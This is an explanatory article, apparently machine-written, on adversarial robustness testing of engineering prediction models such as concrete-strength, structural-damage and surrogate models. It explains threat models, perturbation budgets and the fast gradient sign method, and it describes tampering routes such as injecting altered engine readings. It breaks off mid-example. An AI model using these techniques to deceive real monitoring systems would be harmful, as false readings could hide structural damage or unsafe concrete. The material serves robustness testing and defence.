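# Testing Engineering Prediction Models with Adversarial Input Perturbations

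## Prediction models in engineering and the idea of an adversarial test

An adversarial test of a prediction model is a search for small changes to the model's inputs that make its prediction as wrong as possible. Computer scientists developed such tests largely on programs that label photographs. Engineers have since applied them to models that detect damage in structures, estimate the remaining life of engines and help manage construction projects. A change found by search can move a prediction much further than random noise of the same size, so a model that looks accurate in ordinary testing may still fail badly on inputs very close to those it handled well.

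### Learned models and the decisions that follow them

A learned prediction model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples with known inputs and outcomes. A training algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are close to the known outcomes. The model then predicts outcomes that are not yet known. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call these the training and deployment stages in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Predicting a quantity, such as a strength, is called regression, and predicting a label, such as "damaged", is called classification.

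The simplest kind of input is a row of a table. On a large US infrastructure project, technicians cast concrete cylinders from each delivery and crushed them after 7 and 28 days. Islam, Al Muzaddid and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Assessment of Concrete Compressive Strength Prediction at Industry Scale*, used about 70,000 of these tests to train models that predict strength from the water–cement ratio, cement content, temperature and other entries. Their best model had a mean error of about 2.5% at 28 days. Its predictions are meant to help engineers decide whether to accept the concrete or investigate it. One input, the fracture pattern, is known only after the cylinder has been crushed, so the published model is better suited to checking test results than forecasting them. Strength models can also be used before casting. Baten, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *BOxCrete*, use theirs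 to choose a mix, trading strength against embodied carbon. They built a new dataset because the public one, *Concrete Compressive Strength* (Yeh, 1998), which has roughly 1,000 measurements, is nearly thirty years old.

Other models take sensor signals as input. Structural health monitoring, for example, infers damage from readings such as vibration, since few sensors can measure damage directly. *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack* (Champneys, Green and colleagues, 2021) uses records from a three-storey laboratory frame at Los Alamos. A shaker drives the base, accelerometers record the motion of each floor, and a classifier receives 1,640 numbers that describe how strongly the frame responds at each frequency. The classifier uses these to pick one of 17 states, eight of them damaged. A maintenance engineer can use the prediction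 to decide whether to send an inspector. If the model misses damage, the structure may get worse unnoticed, while repeated false alarms cost money and reduce trust in the system.

A site camera system that checks for helmets takes a grid of pixel values as input, about 120,000 for a colour crop of 200 by 200 pixels, and labels each person in view "helmet" or "no helmet". A supervisor may stop someone at the gate because of that label, or may not stop a bare-headed worker because the system gave no alert.

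Construction schedules need a different structure, a graph, which is a set of records and the links between them. Activities on a project depend on one another, and the critical path is the sequence of activities that must finish on time for the project to do so. Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2023), in *Activity networks determine project performance*, argue from 77 real projects that managers need to look beyond that path because the structure of the rest of the network also matters. *Construction Delay Prediction Model Using a Relationship-Aware Multihead Graph Attention Network* (2025) describes a model that predicts delay from linked progress records. On insulation tasks, it scored 67% when the links joined records under the same contract and 77% when they joined nearby locations. The links are therefore inputs too, and someone could get them wrong. Mirjalili, Barghi and Shadrokh Sikari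 (2025), in *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks*, propose that managers use such forecasts to choose which activities to watch, where to send resources and when to replan, though they tested their model only on synthetic and benchmark data.

### What accuracy on held-out data measures

A model can do well on its training data by memorising them, so developers score the finished model on cases kept out of training, called held-out test data. Accuracy is the share of these cases that a classifier labels correctly. For regression models, developers usually report an average error. Champneys and colleagues held out 500 of their 1,700 vibration records and measured an accuracy of 98.6%. Their classifier labelled two undamaged records as damaged and missed no damage. Its other mistakes confused one degree of damage with another.

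The value of such a score depends on how the developers split the data. Islam and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their records to training and 20% to testing. Their 70,000 records covered only 142 mix designs, so nearly every test cylinder must have had very similar cylinders in the training data. Baten and colleagues kept 12 whole mixes out of training, which is a harder test and closer to the decision their model has to support.

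Even with a perfect split between training and test data, held-out accuracy is an average over the test points and does not measure how the model performs on the worst input near each of them. Suppose a model classifies all 500 test records correctly, and someone then changes its answers only at inputs very close to each of the 500. The score stays at 100%, yet every test point now has a failure next to it. Real models are smoother than the one in this example, but held-out accuracy does not measure how much smoother.

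Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the difference down. Let x be an input, f(x) the prediction, y the reference answer (the value taken as correct, from measurement, an accepted formula or a trusted simulation) and L a measure of how wrong the prediction is. Then:

- ordinary test error is the average over test cases of L(f(x), y);
- worst-case error is the average over test cases of the *maximum* of L(f(x′), y), where x′ ranges over all inputs within a distance ε of x.

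A few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to estimate the average. The maximum is much harder to estimate because random sampling can easily miss it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs; a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. If each of the 1,640 numbers in a vibration record can go up or down by one fixed small amount, there are 2¹⁶⁴⁰ combinations, a figure with 494 digits, so the search needs to be directed. The formula also keeps y fixed while x changes. This is harmless for a photograph of a helmet, but much less clearly so when y is a physical quantity that depends on the inputs being tested.

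### The terms of a test

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, chosen by search to make the prediction as wrong as possible within a stated limit called the perturbation budget. Many searches follow the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with each input. Others only try inputs and observe the predictions.

A threat model defines who or what could alter the inputs, which inputs, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. It should also define what counts as a failure. For the concrete model, one might assume that a faulty scale or a dishonest supplier can shift the reported water–cement ratio by up to 0.012 and the cement content by up to 15 lb per cubic yard, but cannot change any other input and has no access to the model's internals. A failure would be a predicted strength above the specified minimum when the true strength is below it. Carlini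 and colleagues call for a threat model even where nobody fears an attacker. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the search found a perturbation that caused the defined failure. Readers also need a random baseline, the failure rate under random perturbations of the same size and kind, to tell what the search contributed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models.

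A white-box search has access to the model's internals, while a black-box search has access only to its answers. In engineering, according to Champneys and colleagues, an insider has white-box access, as does anyone else if the developers have published the model, and an outsider who can send queries has black-box access. They still count an attacker who can read incoming sensor data as black-box, whereas Vassilev and colleagues have an intermediate "gray-box" class for, among others, attackers who hold data similar to the training set. An owner testing a model has good reason to use white-box access, because a model that withstands a white-box search should also withstand a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

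Attacks also differ in timing. Poisoning corrupts the data used to train a model, while evasion changes the inputs to a model that is already trained. *Evaluating the Resilience of Graph Neural Network Architectures* (2026), a study of construction project data, gives falsified historical records as an example of poisoning and spoofed live sensors as an example of evasion. Of the four networks in the study, the one that best withstood poisoning did worst under evasion, so calling it "robust" would mean little without specifying the threat model.

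### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation budget needs a unit, so engineers usually standardise readings by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A change of 1 then means one standard deviation, whatever the original unit. Suppose a perturbation changes three standardised readings by 0.1, −0.2 and 0. Given the spread that Islam and colleagues report, these changes could be a rise of 0.006 in the water–cement ratio, a fall of about 15 lb per cubic yard in cement content, and no change in concrete temperature. Three measures of a perturbation's size are common.

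| Measure | Rule | Size of (0.1, −0.2, 0) | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the readings that changed | 2 | A few faulty or compromised sensors |
| L2 | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | √0.05 ≈ 0.22 | A disturbance spread over a whole signal |
| L-infinity | Take the largest change, ignoring its sign | 0.2 | A tolerance that applies to every reading |

The L2 and L-infinity sizes of a perturbation are close when the input has only three readings, but they can differ widely when it has many. A shift of 0.1 in each of the 1,640 numbers of a vibration record has an L-infinity size of 0.1, an L2 size of about 4 and an L0 size of 1,640. A budget of "0.1" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester states the measure.

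None of the three limits is based on physics. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That argument seems fair for images but weaker for engineering records, where the entries constrain one another and a search may land on a combination that no mix or structure could produce. Vassilev and colleagues report this problem in network security, where methods borrowed from image work yielded infeasible examples. A tester who finds a failure within an L-infinity limit therefore still has to check that the input could occur.

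### Noise, mistakes and tampering

Inputs can be wrong in three ways. The first is noise, the random scatter present in every measurement, which is usually small. The second is mistakes, which are rarer and can be of any size. The concrete records seem to contain a mistake, because the largest water–cement ratio in the table is 3.03, while the mean is 0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.06. A mix with three parts water to one part cement would not be structural concrete, and a misplaced decimal point in 0.303 would explain the entry.

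Champneys and colleagues list several routes for deliberate tampering: impostor sensors, false signals fed to genuine sensors, break-ins to stored data, and insiders with legitimate access. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) describes an attacker who attaches a device to an aircraft's internal data network, records the engine readings and injects altered ones, so that maintenance comes too early or too late.

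A worst-case search can inform an engineer about all three. If no perturbation within a budget causes the failure, no change within that budget will cause it, whether the change comes from noise, a clerk or a saboteur. A search that finds no such perturbation is evidence that none exists, but not proof. The budget also has to cover the case of interest. The entry of 3.03 lies more than 40 standard deviations from the mean, and a test with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 does not cover it. A test that allowed one reading to change by any amount would include it.

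The search cannot measure how often failures would occur. The attack success rate is the same whether random noise would produce the failing input once a week or almost never. To learn how often noise causes failures, an engineer has to measure the noise and sample from it. The rate of mistakes comes from auditing records, and the likelihood of tampering depends on who has access and what they could gain.

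### Early history

The idea of an adversarial test is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, one around Szegedy and one around Biggio, independently used gradients to construct inputs that defeat a classifier. Szegedy's group did so for deep networks that label images, and coined the term "adversarial examples". In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step, so such tests take little computation. Engineering researchers took up the subject several years later. Champneys and colleagues cite one earlier study in process monitoring, on a network trained to detect system failures. Mode and Hoque, who had previously shown that random sensor noise disrupts estimates of remaining engine life, applied the image methods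 to the same task in 2020 and believed their work was the first of its kind in machine prognostics. The paper by Champneys and colleagues appeared online that same year and made a similar claim for structural monitoring. They learned a single transformation that made the classifier mislabel almost every vibration record from the Los Alamos frame.

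## Why small input changes move a prediction, and when that is an error

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that a perturbation found by search can change a prediction far more than random noise of the same size, even when the model is only a weighted sum.

### A weighted sum

Take a model that multiplies each input xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the results, so that its prediction is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose each input may shift by at most e in either direction, which is an L-infinity budget of e. The largest increase comes from pushing every input the full distance, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Input i then adds e|wᵢ| to the prediction, and the total is

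largest change = e × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

Now let a coin decide each direction. On average the pushes cancel, so the expected change is zero and only scatter remains. Each input contributes a variance of e²wᵢ², independent variances add, and the square root of their sum gives the typical size:

typical change = e × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The typical random change is e times the L2 norm of w. With 100 weights of 0.1 and e = 0.1, the largest change is 0.1 × 100 × 0.1 = 1.0, and the typical random change is 0.1 × √(100 × 0.01) = 0.1. The search therefore finds a change ten times as large as the typical random one without moving any input further. For a random perturbation to raise the prediction by at least half the maximum, at least 75 of the 100 coin tosses would have to match the signs of the weights, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries.

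When the weights are equal, a searched change to the inputs moves the prediction more than a random one by a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. This factor could reach about 40 for the 1,640 numbers in a Los Alamos vibration record, but only 3 for a concrete mix described by nine entries. It is smaller when the weights are unequal, and close to 1 if one weight dominates. Models of spectra and images are therefore much more vulnerable to this mechanism than models of short tables.

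Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the individual shifts can be smaller than the precision of the data. An ordinary digital image stores 256 brightness levels per pixel, so anything finer should not affect a classifier's output, yet many such shifts can add up to a large change in it. The corresponding limit for a sensor would be its resolution or calibration tolerance. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. They shifted each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large shift but leaves the digits readable to people, and the error rate rose to 99%.

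### From weights to sensitivities

A neural network has no single weight linking an input to the output. Close to any particular input, however, it behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with derivatives in place of the weights. If the model has several outputs, the derivatives form a table called the Jacobian, J, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The entry in row j and column i is the rate at which output j changes with input i. For a small change δ,

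f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

A model that predicts one number, such as remaining engine life, has a Jacobian with a single row. The result for the weighted sum also applies to this model, so the largest change in the prediction is about e times the sum of the absolute derivatives. The fast gradient sign method applies the same rule to the model's error instead of its output.

It is less clear how far from the starting point the linear approximation holds. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues tested four surrogate models of a heat exchanger, which are fast learned models that stand in for a slow physical simulation. The surrogates predict 15,908 pressures and velocities from 102 inputs. The paper reports that the approximation's error is below 8% for shifts of one standard deviation. But on two of the four surrogates, a white-box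 search that followed gradients did far worse than a black-box search, which would be odd if the models were that close to linear.

Many neural networks consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted these pieces along straight lines through the input space of image classifiers and found more in the direction of a fast gradient sign attack than in a random direction. The Jacobian describes only the piece containing the starting input, so an engineer can use it to start a search but should not report its estimate as the worst case.

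### Concentration and magnitude

Some models respond to nearly all their inputs and others to only a few, which matters a great deal if the threat is one faulty sensor. To measure this, Roy and colleagues take the L2 length of each Jacobian column. The result, sᵢ, is the sensitivity of the whole output to input i. They then compute the effective perturbation dimension:

d_eff = (s₁ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + … + sₙ²).

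The effective number of inputs is the squared sum of the sensitivities divided by the sum of their squares. It runs from 1, when a single input has all the influence, to n, when all n inputs have equal influence. Four inputs with sensitivities 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 4²/4 = 4, while sensitivities of 4, 1, 1 and 0 give 6²/18 = 2. In the second case, one input matters a lot and two matter a little, so the result does not mean that exactly two inputs matter. The result depends on the units of the inputs, so engineers should standardise them first.

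When d_eff is low, changing one input produces much of the change in the prediction that changing all of them would. Roy and colleagues prove that this share is at least 1/√d_eff. In the example with d_eff = 2, it is 4/√18, or 94%. Their proof assumes that different inputs disturb the output in unrelated patterns, so that the size of the combined effect is the square root of the sum of the squared individual effects. They found this roughly true for their surrogates.

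The right-angle rule is false for a model that predicts a single number, because every input then acts on the same quantity and the effects add directly. For the 100 equal weights, the rule would give a largest change of 0.1, but the true figure is 1.0. For a single-output model, the square root of d_eff instead gives the exact factor by which the worst-case change exceeds the typical change from random noise, here √100 = 10. A high d_eff limits what one bad sensor can do, but random-noise tests will then badly understate the worst case if all the inputs can shift at once.

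The error also depends on the size of the sensitivities, which d_eff does not measure because it stays the same when every sensitivity is multiplied by the same number. Sensitivities of 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 also give a d_eff of 2, but a shift of 0.1 in the first input moves the output by 0.004 instead of 0.4. A model with four sensitivities of 5 has a d_eff of 4, the least concentrated possible, and the same shift moves its output by 0.5. Roy and colleagues therefore write the error under attack as a product of magnitude and concentration. Their most concentrated surrogate was not the easiest to push into large errors once three inputs could change. They attribute this to its low overall sensitivity and to a design that restricts the shapes its output can take.

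### Thresholds in tree models

Derivatives don't show how small input changes affect the predictions of decision trees, which engineers often use for tabular data such as mix designs. A tree puts each input through a series of comparisons, such as whether the water–cement ratio is below 0.400, until it reaches an end point called a leaf. All inputs in a leaf get the same prediction, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and the prediction jumps at the thresholds.

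Suppose the leaf below that threshold predicts 6,000 psi and the leaf above it predicts 5,400 psi. Raising the ratio from 0.399 to 0.401 then lowers the prediction by 600 psi, although the ratio has changed by only a thirtieth of its standard deviation in the records of Islam and colleagues. If the specification requires 5,500 psi, the prediction no longer meets it, so the decision changes too. Real concrete weakens gradually as the ratio rises, so nearly all of this drop comes from where the training algorithm put the split. Crossing a threshold near the top of the tree can have an even larger effect, because it sends the input down a branch that compares quite different quantities.

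Most models used in practice combine hundreds of trees, which makes each jump smaller. In a forest that averages 500 trees, a 600 psi jump in one tree moves the forecast by 1.2 psi. Random noise moves inputs across some thresholds that raise the forecast and others that lower it. A search can shift several inputs so that most of the crossings move the forecast in the same direction, much as it matches shifts to the signs of the weights in a weighted sum. Several trees can also jump at once, because trees trained on similar data tend to split at similar input values.

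A gradient-based test may report that a tree model is perfectly robust because the model has no slope to follow. The tester has to read the thresholds from the model or use a black-box search instead.

### Why training produces fragile models

The arithmetic shows how small changes add up, but not why training produces a model in which they add up so badly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that the cause lies in the data. They call a pattern in the input useful if it goes with the right label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness. If a faint texture helps to tell cats from dogs, the network will learn it, and a perturbation that alters the texture will change the predicted label without changing anything a person would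 notice. On this view, the model has learned something true about its data that is, in their words, "highly predictive, yet brittle".

Their main evidence is an experiment that Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They took each training photograph, say of a cat, searched for a small perturbation that made a trained network label it as another class, say "dog", and stored the perturbed photograph under that label. Almost all of the resulting set looks mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network only on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

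The network scored 62.0%, compared with 10% for guessing and 94.1% for normal training. A harsher version of the test moved every label to the next class in a fixed order, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that had learned only the visible content would have scored close to zero, but this one scored 33.4%. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

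Not all perturbations work that way. Crawford and colleagues also built perturbations that fooled one network but not copies of it retrained from different random starting points. Training on those gave 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy in the two versions, no better than guessing. They call these quirks of one particular trained model adversarial bugs. To see how common bugs are, they ran a standard attack on a network and checked how far each successful perturbation moved the retrained copies' predictions. With a budget of 1/255 of the brightness range, about 64% of the successful perturbations hardly moved the copies' predictions (by less than a tenth of the usual distance between the two classes), which suggests that they mostly exploited quirks of the attacked network. At 8/255 the share fell to 0.2%, so these larger perturbations mostly exploited patterns in the data.

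The fragile-pattern account also suggests removing the fragile patterns from the data, but this works only in part. Crawford and colleagues used a network that already resisted attack to filter CIFAR-10, then trained a new network on the filtered images in the ordinary way. Under attack at 3/255, the new network kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for ordinary training on the original images. At 8/255 it kept 2.0%, while the network used for the filtering kept 61.6%. They attribute this to ordinary training finding fragile patterns again in the filtered images. That fits the argument of *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many fragile patterns are entangled with the robust ones people recognise, which would make it hard to remove only the fragile ones.

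Other explanations attribute the problem to the model or to geometry. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. The number of linear pieces described above is evidence against the simplest form of that idea, and *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to adversarial examples. Neither point seems to refute the claim, since many short pieces with similar slopes can still add up to a large change in the prediction.

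Gilmer, Metz and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). They prove that, for one synthetic dataset, any model with even a small test error makes mistakes close to most inputs.

A more recent proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has neurons by letting the patterns overlap. Each pattern's signal then includes some interference from the others. This does little harm on natural data, where few patterns are active at once, but *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can activate combinations that natural data never produce. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) claims only that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.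 The first paper also notes that a common image network computes 1,000 class scores from 512 internal numbers, so some overlap is unavoidable. A damage classifier with 17 states needs less overlap at its output, although patterns may still overlap in its inner layers.

These accounts can all be partly right, and most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Crawford and colleagues' check is still useful to engineers because it is easy to repeat. The engineer retrains the model several times from different random starts and feeds the failing inputs to every copy. If the copies fail too, the cause is probably a pattern in the data, such as a faint vibration that happened to accompany damage on the laboratory frame, and averaging the copies will not fix the error. If they do not fail, averaging may help. The check assumes that retrained copies end up with similar decision boundaries, which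 is doubtful when the dataset is small.

### When a moved prediction is wrong

Whether a change in a prediction is an error depends on how the true answer changes. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that when the classifier and the true boundary between the classes are both linear, adversarial examples exist if an input lies further from the true boundary than from the model's boundary. A perturbation can then move the input across the model's boundary without changing its true label.

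In regression the true answer usually moves as well. A beam that rests on a support at each end and carries a load P at the centre deflects there by

PL³ / 48EI,

where L is the span, E the stiffness of the material and I a measure of the cross-section's resistance to bending. If the span is 2% longer, the deflection is 1.02³ = 1.061 times as large, a rise of 6.1%. A surrogate that raises its prediction by 20% is too sensitive. One that does not move at all is too insensitive.

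If each of the four quantities in the formula can change by 2% in either direction, the deflection rises most, by 12.7%, when the load and span increase and the other two decrease. Choosing the directions at random typically changes the deflection by about 7%. The exact formula would therefore fail a test that counted any change above 10% as a failure.

Roy and colleagues measure the error under attack as the distance from the model's prediction for the unperturbed input, so a perfect surrogate would fail their test wherever the perturbation changed the true output enough. They also prove that a surrogate that closely matches a real system, including its slopes, must share that system's sensitivity, and they present this as a limit on how robust an accurate model can be. The beam example suggests a milder reading, because an accurate surrogate's prediction has to change when the deflection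 changes, and the theorem does not show that the new prediction is wrong.

A later paper from the same group, *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026), measures error better by running the physics solver on the perturbed input and comparing the model's prediction with the solver's answer. On Burgers' equation, a simple standard model of viscous flow, the error of an ordinarily trained surrogate rose from 3.27% on clean inputs to 12.15% on adversarially perturbed ones. The 12.15% is real model error because the solver's answer already accounts for the change in input.

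The better measure takes more computation. Each heat-exchanger simulation took 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor, and a search over three inputs may try up to 18,000 candidates for every test case, which is too many to simulate. Simulating only the final perturbation for each of the 310 test cases is feasible. It would take roughly 230 to 465 hours and would distinguish the surrogate's mistakes from real changes in the flow.

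### Real changes and false readings

In the beam calculation, the span really was 2% longer. If someone instead enters the span as 2% too long by mistake, the true deflection is unchanged, and even the exact formula gives an answer 6.1% too high.

Let x be the true condition, x′ the reading that the model receives, g the exact relationship and f the model. The total error splits into two parts:

f(x′) − g(x) = [f(x′) − g(x′)] + [g(x′) − g(x)].

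The first bracket is model error, the difference between the prediction and the correct answer for the same input. The second is propagated input error, which even an exact model would make if given the false reading. If the reading is true, x′ equals x and the second bracket is zero. The table gives the errors of three surrogates when the input span is 2% above the original, with the original deflection set to 1.

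| Surrogate | Prediction | Model error | Total error if the span really is longer | Total error if the reading is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.061 | 0 | 0 | +0.061 |
| Too sensitive | 1.200 | +0.139 | +0.139 | +0.200 |
| Does not move | 1.000 | −0.061 | −0.061 | 0 |

The surrogate whose prediction does not move has the smallest error in the last column, because its model error happens to cancel the propagated error. A test that used only false readings and measured only the total error would rank it above the exact formula.

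Separating model error from propagated input error also helps an engineer decide what to repair. Retraining can reduce model error, while reducing propagated input error requires better instruments, checks on data entry or a second measurement. With a second measurement, the model can predict more accurately than the exact formula, because if two readings of the same span disagree, at least one must be wrong.

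Redundant readings complicate the definition. If a search finds a vibration record that no structure could produce, g(x′) is undefined. The tester can still compare the prediction with the known state of the frame, which has not changed, but cannot tell how much of the error an exact model would also have made.

### Models that do not move enough

Most adversarial tests look for predictions that change when they should not. A model can also fail by keeping its prediction when a change to the input alters the true answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defined inputs that cause this second failure as invariance-based adversarial examples. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that protecting a model against the first failure can cause the second.

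For a given input, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the true label. If developers make the model give the same answer for every change up to a size larger than ε*, it must be wrong for at least one input in that range. A smaller limit avoids this error, but the model may then remain too sensitive to larger changes that don't affect the true label. A measure of size that ranked all changes by how much they alter the input's meaning would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

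An experiment on handwritten digits demonstrated the effect. For each of 100 test images, a program found a training image of a different digit, rotated and shifted it to match, and changed the test image towards it within a fixed limit. A researcher also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. When pixel brightness could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, people agreed on a different digit from the original for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

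The researchers gave these images to a model with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the ordinary test images, no change within that budget could alter its correct answer. The model matched the original label on 96% of the automated images but agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same, and for many of these images the answer should have changed.

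Undefended models make this mistake less often. On images that people had relabelled, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained to withstand perturbations of that size never did.

All of these models scored 99% on ordinary held-out digits, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is because the dataset contains almost nothing halfway between a 3 and a 5, which lets a model ignore large changes without lowering its score. Structural data may have the same weakness if a laboratory records only an intact frame and a few fixed levels of damage.

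Suppose a detector receives only a structure's natural frequency, and its developers train it to ignore shifts of up to 3% because temperature changes the frequency too. In the simplest model, a mass on a spring, the frequency varies with the square root of the stiffness, so a 5% loss of stiffness lowers it by about 2.5%. The detector will raise fewer false alarms, but it will miss every 5% loss of stiffness that starts from the normal frequency. Proving the detector robust to 3% shifts would therefore also prove that it misses this damage. Adding a temperature reading would let the detector account for temperature and still respond to the rest of the shift.

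Unlike people who work with images, engineers often have a formula or a solver for the true answer, so they can search for the input x′ that maximizes the surrogate's error, |f(x′) − g(x′)|. This finds predictions that change too much as well as those that change too little. If the solver is too slow for this search, engineers can still simulate a few important changes, such as a known loss of stiffness, and check that the prediction moves by about the right amount.

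## How an adversarial test is run

Before searching for harmful inputs, an engineer needs to define failure, set a budget for each input and list the physical constraints. The example here is an invented model that predicts the seven-day strength of concrete in megapascals (MPa). Its prediction rises by 6 MPa for each standard deviation of extra cement (60 kg per cubic metre), falls by 5 MPa for each standard deviation of extra water (15 kg per cubic metre), and rises by 4 MPa for each standard deviation of extra curing temperature (5 °C). The standard deviations are also invented.

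### Defining the failure

Suppose a contractor is allowed to remove the props under a slab once the concrete reaches 30 MPa. The dangerous error is predicting 30 MPa or more for weaker concrete. An underestimate only delays the work, so the test should search for overestimates. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware detectors, whose makers may care only about malicious programs that the detector classifies as harmless.

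*On Assessing ML Model Robustness* (Awadid and Robert) describes a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy machine learning. Engineers first state the largest output deviation they can tolerate at a given perturbation intensity. If the measured deviation is slightly too large, they may reduce the intensity until the deviation is acceptable. This is a reasonable way to measure how much perturbation a model can withstand, but the model has still failed the original requirement.

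The tester also has to decide whether to count cases that the model already gets wrong. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) attacks only rows that the model classified correctly. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which compares attacks on tabular models, counts any wrong label after the attack as a success. One of the models it tested was only 66.5% accurate, so by that definition the attack success rate is about a third before any input is changed.

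### Setting the budgets

Each budget should be based on something an engineer can measure or justify. The table lists such budgets for one batch of the invented concrete, with 350 kg of cement and 800 kg of sand per cubic metre.

| Input | Source of error | Budget | In standard deviations | Largest effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | Scale accurate to 1% | 3.5 kg | 0.06 | 0.35 MPa |
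| Water | Sand moisture misjudged by 0.5% of the sand's weight | 4 kg | 0.27 | 1.33 MPa |
| Temperature | Thermometer accurate to 1 °C | 1 °C | 0.20 | 0.80 MPa |

Together these errors can raise the prediction by about 2.5 MPa. A single budget of 0.1 standard deviations for every input can raise it by only 1.5 MPa, because it allows more error in the cement reading than the scale would cause and much less error in the water reading than would occur in practice. Nassiri and colleagues use one budget for all inputs, from 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations, and acknowledge that the largest may be unrealistic for some of them.

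An L0 budget of one suits data-entry errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or pounds entered as kilograms, and lets the affected field take any value the entry form accepts. For tampering, the budget depends on the threat model. For example, a supplier who falsifies the cement content is limited to changes that the site's checks on delivery records would miss.

### Writing down the constraints

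The tester also needs explicit constraints to rule out inputs that could never occur:

- **Ranges.** Water content cannot be negative.
- **Mix proportions.** If a table lists water, cement and the water–cement ratio, the ratio must equal the first divided by the second. The volumes of the ingredients must also add up to the volume of the batch.
- **Whole numbers.** A building cannot have 6.3 storeys.
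- **Valid categories.** Many tables store a category such as cement type as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. This is called one-hot encoding, and exactly one column must contain a 1.
- **Correlated sensors.** Two accelerometers on the same floor normally rise and fall together.

Ordinary measures of size are not enough for the last constraint. He and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to how the inputs usually vary together. For two standardised sensor readings with a correlation of 0.95, raising both by 0.2 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.20, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.2 gives 1.26. Both changes have the same L2 and L-infinity sizes.

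A broken sensor can disagree with its neighbour. If the threat is a false reading, the perturbed inputs only have to pass the plant's input checks, which may accept readings that no real structure could produce.

A search can enforce constraints through penalties or repairs, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) uses both. Its search lowers a candidate's score for each constraint the candidate breaks, and repairs the candidate after every step, for example by recalculating a ratio from its parts.

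Repairing adversarial samples only after the search ends can undo a successful attack. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, ran an attack designed for images on a model that detects network intrusions. Without constraints, the attack changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold only 0 or 1. When they rounded and corrected the finished samples, the figure fell to 42.9%. Some of that drop is appropriate, since the uncorrected samples were impossible. But a search that respected the constraints from the start might have found valid failures that the repair missed.

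### Searching with gradients

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

1. Calculate the gradient of the model's error with respect to each input.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move every input by the full budget in the direction of its sign.

As a formula, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J), where ε is the budget and ∇J is the gradient of the error.

In the invented strength model, the error to increase is an overestimate, so the signs are those of the sensitivities: plus for cement, minus for water and plus for temperature. With a budget of 0.1, the prediction rises by

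0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.5 MPa.

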